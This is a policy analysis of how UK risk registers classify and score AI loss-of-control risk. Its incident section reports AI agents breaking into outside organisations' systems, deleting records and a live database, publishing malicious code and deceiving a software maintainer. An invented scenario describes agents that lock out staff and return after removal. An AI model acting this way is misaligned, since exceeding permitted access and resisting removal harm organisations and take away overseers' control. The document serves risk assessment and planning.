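Jarvis did not say whether officials had considered such a scenario for the 2026 edition or, if they had, why they decided against it. He also did not say whether anyone would bring the department's scenarios into the classified national assessment, where specialists could challenge them and compare their scores with those of floods and pandemics. Ministers often decline to announce a document's contents before publication, so the lack of a yes or no reveals little. But he could have explained why the existing treatment was enough without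 disclosing those contents.

On the day Mohamed's question was tabled, the technology department was asked how it defines AI loss of control and whether other departments use the same definition. Kanishka Narayan, a junior minister there, replied on 5 March that many experts take the possibility seriously and that the AI Security Institute is studying whether models could evade human control and whether they tend to act against their operators' wishes. He did not give a definition or say whether departments share one.

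Without a common definition, one department could reasonably classify loss of control as chronic, meaning the gradual form, while another classifies it as acute, meaning the sudden form.

Political pressure has increased since then. Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, reported in July that more than 125 UK lawmakers supported a campaign on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. The campaign group ControlAI wants the government to formally recognise superintelligence as a threat to national and global security. This would be a different step from adding it to the register, because a government can call something a threat in a speech or a strategy without requiring any department to write a scenario.

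### The duty on owners of acute risks

The two documents are still linked, because the UK Government requires owners of acute risks to show at every update how chronic risks such as AI affect those acute risks.

The duty is easy to apply to flooding. The department that owns the flood scenarios can ask climate scientists how much heavier the rain will become, then adjust the likelihood or water depth in those scenarios.

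The duty is much less helpful for loss of control. It refers risk owners to chronic risks as the CRA describes them, and the CRA's AI entry covers criminals, hostile states and job losses, but not an AI system acting outside human control. The duty also does not require anyone to write a new scenario when a chronic risk could cause a different kind of emergency.

Under the guide, a conscientious risk owner, such as the department responsible for digital resilience failure, could still usefully ask what would happen if the fault were an AI agent that kept undoing the repairs. But the result would be a paragraph in a scenario about faulty software, and the writer would probably treat the AI system's resistance as a complication rather than the main problem for responders.

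### Arguments for and against the chronic label

The best reason to call AI a chronic risk is that it affects so many other risks. The CRA's diagram has seven connections, which a single dot on the register's chart could not represent. A department that wants to know how AI will change fraud, employment and biological weapons needs a description of the trend and needs to consider it when making policy. Much of what governments can do about AI is also policy work, such as testing models, funding research and passing laws, which has to happen long before any emergency.

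Supporters of the chronic risk label can argue that there is no agreement on what an AI emergency would look like. The House of Lords Library describes the pathways to loss of control as theoretical, and their likelihood and impact as uncertain. Including a scenario that half the experts consider impossible might weaken planners' confidence in the rest of the register. The CRA's method suits this kind of uncertainty better because it doesn't require anyone to estimate likelihood as a percentage.

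There is also a practical argument for treating AI as a long-term risk. Local emergency planners have limited time and most have other worries, and it is hard to see what planners in a coastal area would do differently after reading an entry on AI loss of control. The 2026 guide has a table of example priorities for England's 38 local resilience forums, the partnerships of emergency services, councils and health bodies that plan for each area. Only Gloucestershire and Nottinghamshire have cyber security among their examples, and none has AI. The table is illustrative, and every forum also plans for hazards such as floods and pandemics.

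These are good arguments for a chronic entry, but much weaker ones against also having an acute entry. If an AI system disabled hospital networks and resisted removal, that would meet every part of the government's definition of an acute risk. Some evidence also suggests that AI incidents can be discrete events. Ahmed quotes an OpenAI statement that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had "detected and contained" an AI agent that broke into its systems in July 2026.

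The argument from disagreement conflates being continuous with being hard to estimate. A risk can be one without the other. The UK Government did not cite novelty when it explained in 2025 why it does not score chronic risks. If officials call a risk chronic because they can't score it, they are using the category for difficult cases, whether or not those risks are continuous.

Waiting for an agreed scenario is also somewhat circular. In the register's procedure, agreement comes only after an owner has drafted a scenario and specialists have criticised it. While loss of control stays outside the procedure, nobody in the national system has to write that draft.

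Even if everyone in government takes the danger seriously, labelling AI a chronic risk leaves it without a scenario or a score, so the government's general check of its response capabilities may be the only route into emergency planning. Stix and colleagues wrote their study of loss of control partly to give officials tools they could use now to prepare for a future threat. Whittaker writes in *Preparing for AI Emergencies* that in September 2025 CLTR examined the UK's readiness for AI-related security incidents and warned that the risk of major incidents was growing.

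The usability argument is the strongest of the three, because every extra entry takes up some of a planner's attention. But the register already includes nuclear miscalculation abroad and deliberate disruption of satellites, which local forums have little influence over. National entries of this kind are mainly for ministries and companies that run infrastructure.

### Pandemics and antimicrobial resistance

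The government has already had to distinguish acute from chronic risks for infectious disease. It lists pandemics in the register as an acute risk and antimicrobial resistance in the CRA. Both involve microbes, kill large numbers of people and have to be dealt with by the health services, so comparing them can show what officials mean by acute and chronic.

The number of deaths does not distinguish chronic risks from acute ones. In the 2023 register, the UK Government estimated that antimicrobial resistance causes 7,600 deaths a year in the UK and almost 1.3 million worldwide. The UK figure is more than seven times the threshold for the highest band on the register's scale, which starts at just over 1,000 deaths.

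How long the harm lasts doesn't determine whether the government classes a risk as chronic. The guide assumes that a pandemic would put extra pressure on health and social care for several years, yet the government treats it as a time-bound event. A pandemic also needs long-term policy as much as antimicrobial resistance does, since vaccine research and disease surveillance have to be in place before the first case.

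Unlike antimicrobial resistance, a pandemic has a beginning, after which the government has to do things it was not doing before, such as opening emergency centres, redirecting hospital staff and issuing instructions to the public. With resistance, the number of infections that drugs cannot treat rises gradually, and the government responds with a five-year plan to reduce the need for antimicrobials, use existing ones better and develop new ones.

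By this test, general progress in AI and the gradual handover of decisions to it belong with antimicrobial resistance, while sudden loss of control belongs with pandemics. People might not notice the first hours of a sudden loss of control, just as they might not notice the first infections in a pandemic. Once they did, they would have to isolate networks, keep hospitals running without them and decide which services to switch off.

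Strict loss of control, the permanent form, does not fit well as either an acute or a chronic risk, because it could begin suddenly but has no end. An acute entry would therefore have to describe the bounded form, in which people eventually regain control. Officials could defend that choice because the register's purpose is to help people respond and recover.

The comparison with pandemics shows which category a sudden loss of control would belong to, but provides no evidence that one will happen. Officials who think it practically impossible within five years could accept everything above and still leave it out of the register, but they would have to say that they were excluding it because it is too unlikely.

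Health planning also shows how the two categories can work together. The UK Health Security Agency's *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA)* (2026) covers infectious diseases, environmental hazards and other acute health emergencies over the next five years. Clinical Services Journal's *UKHSA publishes first Health Security Risk Assessment in boost to pandemic preparedness* reports that the agency assessed each scenario for likelihood and impact and set out a response plan. The agency also found that antimicrobial resistance would strongly influence how several of the risks affect the country.

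Officials can apply antimicrobial resistance to existing outbreak scenarios. They can take a disease, assume that the usual drugs fail, and estimate the additional deaths. For AI loss of control, they have the long-term trend but no equivalent emergency scenario.

### Entries on both sides of the line

The table shows how the government has divided several subjects between the two documents, based on the CRA and the known entries in the 2025 and 2026 registers.

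| Subject | Chronic risk in the CRA | Examples of acute risks in the register |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber security | Changes in the nature of cyber security threats | Cyber attacks on infrastructure |
| Terrorism | Changes in the nature of terrorism | Attacks in public places and on transport |
| Climate | Climate change | Flooding, heatwaves |
| Infectious disease | Antimicrobial resistance | Pandemic, outbreak of an emerging disease |
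| Organised crime | Changes in the nature of serious and organised crime | None specific to it |
| AI | Impacts from use and capability of AI | None specific to it |

In the titles for cyber security and terrorism, the chronic risk is a change in the threat, and the acute risk is an attack on a particular target. The CRA's diagrams connect chronic and acute risks directly. The diagram for dominant technology companies, for example, links that chronic risk to the acute risks of a cyber attack on a retail bank and the loss of all transatlantic telecommunications cables.

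AI currently looks more like organised crime, which has an entry as a chronic risk but no separate entry as an emergency. This makes sense for organised crime because gangs do their damage through thousands of separate offences, which seldom amount to a single national emergency. It also makes sense for AI if the only dangers are misuse and social disruption, because the resulting emergencies already have entries under other names. It makes less sense if loss of control is also a danger, because that could be an emergency in its own right.

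An arrangement like the one for cyber security would need changes to both documents. The CRA would need to describe the gradual form, including which decisions people are handing over and how easily they could take them back. The register would need a bounded scenario with a specific target, such as an AI system that takes over part of a hospital or telephone network and resists removal. An organisation that had come to depend on AI for most of its decisions would probably also find a sudden loss of control harder to survive, much as a hospital without working antibiotics would lose more patients in a pandemic.

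Two entries would create some extra work and could cause confusion about which department was responsible for what, but the government has accepted the same drawbacks for cyber security. The timing would also differ. Officials can add an acute risk to the classified assessment whenever the evidence changes, but they describe the CRA as a snapshot and have promised a new one only before the end of the current Parliament, which could last until the summer of 2029.

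## The AI risk register of the UK technology department

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which is responsible for AI policy, has a risk register that ministers say includes AI loss-of-control scenarios. DSIT promised in 2024 to publish the register but does not appear to have done so. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from short written answers to MPs and peers.

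### From the 2023 white paper to a working register

The register grew out of an AI white paper published in March 2023, in which the government proposed that existing regulators, such as those for medicines, energy and data protection, should apply five common principles to AI in their own fields. The principles cover safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and people's ability to contest decisions. Because a risk could fall between two regulators or affect all of them at once, the white paper also proposed a central function to monitor and assess AI risks across the economy. Many respondents to the consultation supported this function and warned of gaps and overlaps without it.

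DSIT set up the Central AI Risk Function (CAIRF) in autumn 2023 and introduced the register the same year, according to Lord Vallance, answering for the department in the House of Lords in December 2024. The department had about 20 people working on AI in February 2023 and more than 160 by the end of the year, including the staff of the AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute).

DSIT's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, the government's consultation response published on 6 February 2024, describes the register as a "single source of truth" on AI risks for regulators, departments and outside groups. It would also help officials find risks that no regulator covered. DSIT planned a targeted consultation in 2024 to check that the register was comprehensive. A new team with backgrounds in data science, engineering, economics and law would examine risks that cut across sectors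 and evaluate whether government and regulators' actions were working.

A register entry written to guide regulation could be quite different from one written for emergency planning. A regulator needs to know who has the legal power to act against a developer, while an emergency planner needs to know how many hospitals might lose their computers and for how long. DSIT may have recorded both, but its published account of the register's purpose is mostly about regulation.

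In the same document, DSIT sorted AI risks into societal harms, misuse risks and autonomy risks. Loss of control fits most naturally in the last group. The department wrote that future AI agents might pursue complex goals with little supervision, raising the question of how people could interrupt them. It did not say whether the register uses the same three groups.

### What ministers have disclosed

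The table sets out what is known from the written answers of 2024 and 2026.

| Feature | What the government has said | What its answers leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | National security, defence, the economy and society | The number of risks |
| Loss of control | The register includes scenarios | Their number, content and definition |
| Contributors | Policymakers and AI experts | Names, and whether outsiders challenge the entries |
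| Scoring | Each risk has a likelihood and an impact | The scales, the assessment period and the scores |
| Ownership | CAIRF owns the register, and other departments own many of the risks | The owner of the loss-of-control scenarios |
| Review | CAIRF identifies and assesses risks continuously | A timetable, or deadlines for action |

Some of these gaps remain even though MPs asked about them. When one asked in 2024 how many risks the register contained, DSIT described who was responsible for it and gave no number. Another asked whether the department had a deadline for acting on a risk once it had added it to the register. Saqib Bhatti, then a DSIT minister, replied that the right plan depends on the nature of the risk. That is a fair reason not to set a single deadline for all risks, but it leaves open whether individual risks have deadlines.

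Ministers have also changed how they describe the register's scope slightly. In September 2024 Feryal Clark, a minister in the new Labour government, listed national security, the economy and society, and Vallance gave the same list three months later. In February 2026 Jarvis added defence, said the register covers the "full spectrum" of AI risks, and mentioned the loss-of-control scenarios. Clark and Vallance had not mentioned these scenarios, perhaps because they were added later, or perhaps because the two ministers had no reason to single them out.

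Jarvis referred to scenarios in the plural but did not say whether they are sudden or gradual, or whether people eventually regain control. These details matter because an official using one of the looser definitions could truthfully say the register includes loss of control without having considered a national emergency.

### The promise to publish

On 19 February 2024 DSIT told an MP that it had an "initial" register, had committed to publishing it, and would start a call for evidence on its contents that spring. In answer to a follow-up question, the department said publication itself would begin in the spring.

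The government changed in July. That December, a member of the House of Lords asked whether ministers still intended to introduce the register that their predecessors had announced. Vallance said that it already existed and that the government was "considering how best to engage the wider public" on AI risks, but he did not repeat the promise to publish it.

There are reasonable arguments for keeping parts of the register secret. An entry might describe how to attack a power network, or include information an AI company shared in confidence. Officials may also write more frankly about their own department's weaknesses if they do not expect journalists to read the register.

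These arguments don't require the whole register to be secret. The government already publishes a version of the classified National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA). *The Orange Book Management of Risk*, the government's guidance on managing risk in public bodies, includes the principle that government will be open about its understanding of risks to the public and how it is handling them. That principle favours publication, though it is advisory, so DSIT can depart from it. A public version would also let outside specialists check the loss-of-control scenarios, which would be especially useful because experts disagree so much about the subject.

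### What a departmental register can do

A departmental register can make a particular person or organisation responsible for a risk. Bhatti said in February 2024 that CAIRF identifies the relevant owners across government, while DSIT is responsible for measures that apply to many AI risks at once. The Home Office, for example, might own the risk of criminals using AI for fraud. No other department is an obvious owner for loss of control, so DSIT itself probably owns that risk.

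The register can also help officials track what the owner has done. Under the Orange Book, a plan for reducing a risk should name the proposed actions, who is accountable for them, what resources they need and when they should be finished. It should also include early warning indicators. For loss of control, one indicator might be a test in which a new model switches off the software that monitors it. DSIT could decide in advance how to respond to such a result, for example by asking the developer for more information or alerting other departments.

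Officials can also use a register to decide what research they need. DSIT's AI Security Institute already studies loss of control. Narayan told Parliament in March 2026 that the Institute's Alignment Project, a funding consortium, was distributing up to £27 million for research on making AI systems follow human goals. A gap in the register's evidence on loss of control would be a good reason to commission more such research.

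It is unclear whether DSIT uses the register this way. On the same day, Narayan answered another MP's question about the risks of advanced AI across government and cited the Institute and the National Security Strategy, but not the register. One short answer is weak evidence, but the department may rely mainly on the Institute for its understanding of advanced AI, in which case the register would be more a list of risks than a basis for decisions.

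A departmental register cannot set planning assumptions for anyone else, because the government's planning assumptions come from the national assessment. Suppose DSIT's register includes a scenario in which an AI system disables hospital networks for two weeks. DSIT could send the scenario to health officials, who might find it useful, but nobody would have to check whether hospitals could cope with such an outage, and a local ambulance service may never learn that the scenario exists.

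DSIT also has limited power over the measures that would reduce the harm. It can fund research and propose laws on AI development, but other bodies run the hospitals, power stations and banks that would have to keep working. Bhatti described mitigation as an effort across government in which DSIT is often not the lead department.

### How a risk reaches the national assessment

The Orange Book applies to all departments and to the public bodies they sponsor. These organisations must either follow its main principles or explain publicly why they have not. The more detailed principles are advisory, including those on escalation, which means passing a risk to someone more senior when the people managing it cannot deal with it alone.

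A department's board should make sure everyone knows who is responsible for each risk and when to escalate it. The board should also agree triggers for bringing urgent problems to it quickly. Public bodies that a department sponsors should escalate risks to the department according to agreed criteria. In DSIT, CAIRF might take a worsening loss-of-control risk to senior officials, who could then take it to the board.

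The Orange Book defines the "principal risks" that boards should concentrate on as those that could seriously affect the organisation's performance or reputation, whereas the national assessment is about harm to the country. An AI system that disabled hospitals would do enormous harm to the public, but it might have little effect on DSIT's own work. A board that applied the definition narrowly could therefore give more attention to a failing computer project than to the risk of such a system.

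How a risk gets from the department to the national assessment is even less clear. The Orange Book sets out principles and leaves organisations to design their own procedures. It refers to the NSRA in its advice to boards on how to look for emerging risks, where information moves from the national assessment to the department. A department's risk can enter the national assessment only through the NSRA's own procedure.

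A risk that scores highly in DSIT's register therefore enters the national assessment only if officials decide to propose it. This discretion is sensible for most departmental risks, since problems such as late building projects don't belong in the NSRA. For AI, DSIT and the Cabinet Office could agree to send any scenario above a certain level of deaths or economic cost to the national assessors, who would decide whether to include it.

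### Registers for the government's own use of AI

Public bodies also keep registers for the AI products they build or buy. The *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026), which the government published on 8 September, explains how to do this. A team that wants to use AI to summarise letters from the public, for instance, would list what could go wrong, score each risk, and name an owner and record the planned response for each. The toolkit has nine categories of risk, including cost, fairness, security and legal compliance. Loss of control is not one of them, although the risk of an unreliable or unsafe system would fit under technical robustness or risks to people and the environment.

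The toolkit and the national register both score likelihood from one to five, but the same number means very different things.

| Chance of the event | Score in the toolkit | Score in the national register |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5% | 1 | 2 |
| 3% | 1 | 3 |
| 10% | 2 | 4 |
| 30% | 3 | 5 |
| 90% | 5 | 5 |

The national scores apply to a period of two or five years, while the toolkit's table of likelihoods does not specify a period.

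The toolkit then multiplies likelihood by impact. A catastrophe with a 3% chance of happening scores five (1 × 5), which ranks it below a minor problem with a 60% chance and an impact of two, which scores eight (4 × 2). Teams can adjust the weights, and the method is reasonable for a project manager whose daily problems are mostly small and frequent. It would be a poor way to rank loss of control, where the concern is an unlikely event with extreme consequences. DSIT has not disclosed the scales in its own register, so outsiders could not interpret a likelihood score of two even if they learned it.

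The two kinds of register are connected. The *AI Risk Management Toolkit* encourages departments to keep a central log of their AI risks and share it with CAIRF and the Government Digital Service, which helps departments with technology. CAIRF is also preparing common scenarios and mapping the causes of AI risks. If several departments reported that AI agents had exceeded their permissions, CAIRF would have some evidence for its loss-of-control scenarios.

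That evidence would be incomplete because the logs cover only what public bodies do with AI. Developers of the most capable systems test and use them internally before any department can buy them, and a dangerous failure could happen at that stage.

### Do registers change decisions?

The National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament, published *Risk management in government* on 18 November 2026. The office examined how well central government bodies manage risks of every kind, from pandemics to failed projects. It concluded that many had improved, but mostly in their tools, frameworks and processes. The bodies varied greatly in how far they used risk management to make decisions, and in how they handled emerging threats and risks that cut across organisations.

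The auditors also polled risk professionals in government. Infosecurity Magazine reports that 58% said they were typically brought in too late to shape decisions. Many departments define how much risk they are willing to take (their risk appetite), but only 47% of respondents said that this informs decisions. The auditors found "limited evidence" that advice from risk professionals had changed major decisions. One reason was that the leaders of risk teams are often too junior to attend the meetings where senior officials make decisions.

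These findings are not specific to AI, and they do not show that DSIT's register is ineffective. The survey figures are also the opinions of people who might want more influence. A risk professional brought in late may still improve how a department carries out a decision, and some late advice probably would have made no difference earlier.

Even so, the findings are a reason not to treat a register entry as proof that the government has acted. The auditors found that government bodies vary greatly in how they handle emerging risks and risks that cut across organisations, and loss of control is both. Moving the scenarios into the national assessment would put them in front of the officials who check whether the country's response capabilities are adequate, though ministers could still ignore the entry.

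An organisation can correctly record a risk and still be harmed by it, as the British Library was. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the library had identified the risk from outside companies' growing access to its computer systems and had planned changes, but attackers got in before it made them. Checking for similar delays in DSIT's preparations for loss-of-control scenarios would require knowing which protective measures the department has planned, when each is due and whether any are late.

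## The AI agent incidents of 2026, scored on the UK register's scales

DSIT has not published its loss-of-control scenarios, so outsiders cannot see how it scores them. But they can write their own scenario and score it on the national register's published scales. Since the summer of 2026, they have also had some evidence to base it on. In several incidents that year, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) got into the computers of organisations unconnected to their tasks.

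### What the agents did and how much harm followed

In the most serious case, agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face and were in its live systems from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, with no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. According to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026), OpenAI later said the incident had not affected customer data or the availability of services, although some agents had copied private test data into a public dataset. By these accounts, both from the companies involved, the harm consisted of exposed data and the cost of investigating and repairing the breach.

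OpenAI's delay in noticing the breach is more worrying than the damage. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) dates the first related activity to May, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several warning signs. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, six days after Hugging Face shut the agents out.

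In June an OpenAI research agent accessed a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Tribune Online's *What Happens When Autonomous AI Agents Go Rogue?* lists this event without mentioning any effect on patients or payments. It also lists a false homicide tip that an Anthropic model sent to Philadelphia police in July. At worst, the tip would have wasted detectives' time.

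Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs for similar cases and found six in which its Claude models had reached the systems of three outside organisations, according to *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), an analysis by the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. Someone had mistakenly left the test environment connected to the internet. At one business, a model downloaded user data and deleted records. Another model got into unrelated accounts before stopping, and a third published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports a fourth incident, in which an early version of a Claude model read a user's personal information on a third party's system.

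The UK's own case occurred while the AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing seven models on a cybersecurity exercise. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs, in 10 of which agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. In the worst sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive its maintainer, who refused the code. AISI stopped the runs within about an hour of discovering the problem and found no resulting real-world harm. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* points out that AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' safety filters, so they had not escaped from anything.

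These incidents all happened in tests or research settings, but one small case happened in ordinary use. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses, while trying to fix an unrelated problem.

None of these accounts includes a death, an injury, or an estimated loss in the millions of pounds, where the register's economic scale starts. All of the incidents are deviations on the scale that Stix and colleagues use.

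Several things kept the harm small. The agents reached a model-hosting company, some businesses and a statistics website, none of which runs a hospital or a power network. They also seem to have had no broader goal; IST found that they were only trying to complete the task at hand, or to appear to complete it. Once people noticed what was happening, they could still cut off the agents' access.

Some of this was luck. AISI wrote that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on an alert person rather than a technical barrier. IST adds that Hugging Face was an unusual victim because it uses AI in its defences. A hospital trust with older equipment and a smaller security team might have taken much longer to notice.

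### A worst case that officials could score

The scenario below, including its numbers, is invented and is meant as the kind of draft a risk owner might submit for specialists to criticise.

A company maintains software for many large organisations and gives AI agents the access they need to find and repair faults. During a routine job the agents exceed their permissions and spread into customers' networks, including those of hospitals, a bank and a mobile phone operator. They change settings and lock out staff because this helps them finish the job. For five days hospitals in several regions work on paper, many card payments fail and mobile coverage is patchy. Engineers remove the agents from one network, then find them there again the next morning. The engineers regain full control after three weeks by rebuilding the affected systems. Delayed ambulances and postponed treatment cause 120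 deaths and 600 other casualties, and the economy loses £3 billion.

The incidents are precedents for some of this. Agents entered outside organisations' systems, and in both the OpenAI and AISI cases they cooperated with one another. There is also some evidence of persistence. *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* (2026), on the Russian technology site andreyex.ru, reports that in October about 40 agents in an outside experiment probed the live website of Epoch AI, a research organisation. When the researchers moved the experiment to a copy of the site, some agents found their way back to the real one. The researchers had given them an impossible task and told them never to give up, so this is weak evidence about normal use.

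No incident has yet disabled an essential service or taken weeks to contain, so those parts of the scenario are extrapolation, as in any worst case that goes beyond past events.

Some people in the industry would consider the scenario too mild. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in September that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause possibly hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He was arguing for slower AI development and did not say how likely this was. But the method requires officials to score the worst plausible form of the risk, so an official who found his version plausible would have to score that instead.

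### Scoring the impact

Three of the harms have published thresholds.

| Harm | Assumption | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 120 | 3 |
| Casualties | 600 | 4 |
| Economic cost | £3 billion | 4 |
| Essential services | Hospitals, payments and phones disrupted for five days | No published threshold |

The most severe consequences mainly determine the overall score, so the scenario probably scores four ("significant"). Doubling the deaths to 240 would raise the fatalities score to four but would not change the overall score. The economic estimate matters more, because a loss of £10 billion or more would reach the top band.

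Existing entries offer a rough check on the score of four. Digital resilience failure, the entry based on the 2024 software outage, scores four in the 2026 edition. In the UK Government's 2025 matrix, failure of the national electricity transmission system scores five, and the simultaneous loss of all fixed and mobile communications scores three (moderate). Four is defensible, but a sceptical reviewer could argue for three, because patchy mobile coverage and hospitals working on paper might not be much worse than a total loss of communications.

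### Malicious or non-malicious

If the scenario has a 0.3% chance of happening in any one year, it would score two as a malicious risk and three as a non-malicious one, as in the earlier example. At some other yearly chances, both labels would give the same score.

| Yearly chance | Over two years | Score if malicious | Over five years | Score if non-malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.1% | 1 | 0.25% | 2 |
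| 0.15% | 0.3% | 2 | 0.75% | 2 |
| 0.3% | 0.6% | 2 | 1.5% | 3 |
| 0.7% | 1.4% | 3 | 3.5% | 3 |
| 2% | 4% | 3 | 10% | 4 |
| 4% | 8% | 4 | 18% | 4 |
| 10% | 19% | 4 | 41% | 5 |

This assumes that the yearly chance stays the same, which is a reasonable approximation for earthquakes but a poor one for a technology that changes every few months. If the chance starts at 0.2% and doubles each year, the two-year figure is still about 0.6%, but the five-year figure rises to about 6%. The label now changes the score by two points, from two to four. Officials would miss most of the risk if they used the shorter period, but to use the longer one they would have to forecast AI systems that nobody has built.

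The 2025 register describes malicious risks as threats from "malign actors who seek to do us harm". The scenario is non-malicious by that wording, because nobody in it intends the harm and the agents are trying to finish a repair. AISI explained its own incident similarly, concluding that the agents acted as they did to solve the exercise.

There are two reasons to hesitate. The argument for a shorter period is that threats change quickly, and this applies at least as much to AI. The method for assessing attacks also suits the available evidence on AI better than methods designed for floods, because tests can measure what a model can do and, less reliably, how often it acts outside its instructions.

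A sensible compromise would be to classify the scenario as non-malicious, score it over five years, and estimate its likelihood from capability, vulnerability and the model's tendency to exceed its instructions. The published method does not describe this hybrid, but does not seem to rule it out. If a person deliberately released the agents, the scenario would count as malicious, and the risk owner could add it as a variation.

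### When control never returns

If engineers instead never regained control and the harm kept growing, the impact score would soon reach five and stay there, because the top band has no upper limit.

Extending the scale shows how much it leaves out. If the bands for deaths kept growing about fivefold, level five would end at 5,000 deaths, level six at 25,000 and level seven at 125,000. The death of everyone in the UK, about 69 million people, would score eleven.

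The missing bands matter when comparing risks. The five-day scenario, with a 1.5% chance of killing 120 people, has about two expected deaths over five years. An event with a one in 100,000 chance of killing the whole population over the same period would have 690. On the matrix, the second event would score one for likelihood and five for impact, the same as an accident with a 0.1% chance of killing 1,100 people, which has about one expected death.

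Expected deaths are not the only basis for planning, and some people distrust calculations that multiply a tiny, uncertain probability by an enormous loss. They have a point, because no one can tell whether the probability of an event of this kind is one in 100,000 or one in a million. The register does not multiply its scores, so the gap matters mainly if someone uses the matrix to set spending on prevention.

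The scale is also hard to apply to a permanent loss of control that kills nobody. Suppose agents that nobody can remove cost the economy £2 billion a year. The economic score would be four after one year and five after five years. The published method takes account of how long harm lasts, but it has no rule for when to stop counting costs that never end.

### What incident counts can tell an assessor

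The 0.3% was an assumption, and finding a real figure to replace it is the hardest part of the exercise. Incident counts are one possible source. *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, reports more than 300 incidents in July, nearly twice as many as in June. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience counted 11.3 a day in the 30 days to 7 August, compared with an earlier peak of 10.5 a day in March.

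These figures are based on a broad definition of "loss of control". The OECD entry includes systems that lied or ignored instructions, so most of the cases may be closer to a chatbot disobeying a user than to a national emergency. The totals also depend on how many people use agents and how many journalists are looking for stories. An increase in either could have raised the July totals even if agents behaved no worse.

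Even a perfect count of small incidents would not be enough to calculate the chance of a large one, because we would also need to know what share of small incidents become large. No incident has become a catastrophe so far, but this is weak evidence that the chance is low. Ten years without a catastrophe would be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a yearly chance as high as 26%. Ruling out a yearly chance of 0.3% would take about a thousand years without one.

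Counts can also be wrong because people misjudge an incident's cause. When technical failures hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the US aviation regulator in November, the US homeland security secretary said a contact in the technology industry suspected superintelligence. IBTimes UK reports that the causes were a network-capacity problem, a software bug and the installation of a router. Conversely, an organisation that finds an intruder in its network may never learn that it was an AI agent.

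### What tests can tell an assessor

Tests produce rates, which look more useful. In AISI's exercise, 10 of 122 runs (about 8%) included unsanctioned action. Of the 19 unsanctioned actions, Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in a single run. That implies unsanctioned action in about nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21%), one of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol (3%) and none of the 44 with the other five models.

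Anthropic's review found that a model reached an outside organisation's systems in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. AISI's rate is almost 2,000 times higher, but it measures something different. AISI counted any harmful action outside the exercise, while Anthropic counted only cases of reaching an outside organisation's systems, across a much wider collection of tests. The gap is a reason not to treat either figure as the natural rate at which agents misbehave.

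AISI said it could not tell how likely the behaviour was elsewhere. It had removed filters that the public versions of the models have, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions had led the agent to believe the task had no legitimate solution. Most of the 19 actions came from one agent's continuous effort, so they are not 19 independent pieces of evidence. It is also unclear whether the agents knew they were dealing with real people. A model that believes it is in a game may break rules more readily than one doing real work, or it may behave better because it suspects a test.

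An assessor could try to estimate the chance of the five-day scenario by combining test results with other estimates. This would mean multiplying four factors: how often agents take serious unsanctioned action, how often they get past containment, how often they then reach essential services, and how often people need days to stop them. If each estimate could be three times too high or too low, the product could be 81 times too high or too low. The whole range from the top of the lowest likelihood band to the bottom of the highest is a factor of only 125. Carlucci and colleagues were right that this approach is not ready to supply a figure, though officials who listed the steps would at least see which one they know least about.

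### The Delphi study of 272 experts

The remaining option is to ask experts. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. The study had three rounds between September and November 2025. The 272 participants came from 37 countries, and 214 completed every round.

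Participants considered 24 AI risks over a five-year horizon and rated only those in which they claimed expertise. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. They did this twice, first assuming that governments and companies took no additional AI-specific measures, and then assuming that they made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

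Loss of control was not one of the 24 risks, but two of them are close to it.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe with no new measures | With pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| AI that pursues goals in conflict with human ones | About 17% | 9% |

Dangerous capabilities had the highest figure of all the risks, with a 95% confidence interval from 16.9% to 26.4%. That category is broad and includes people misusing a powerful system, so the row on conflicting goals matches loss of control better.

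On the UK scale, 9% and 17% over five years both score four for likelihood. With an impact score of five, the risk would be in the same cell of the matrix as a pandemic. A government that accepted these figures would struggle to explain why its register left the risk out.

There are good reasons not to accept these figures as they stand. Saeri and colleagues describe them as a summary of what experts believe, not as calibrated frequencies. The participants were specialists in AI risk rather than forecasters with a record of accurate predictions, and some had nominated themselves. Earlier research found that specialists often give much higher probabilities for extreme outcomes than skilled general forecasters do. Participants disagreed most about the most severe outcomes, especially for risks such as conflicting goals, which have no past frequency on which to base an estimate.

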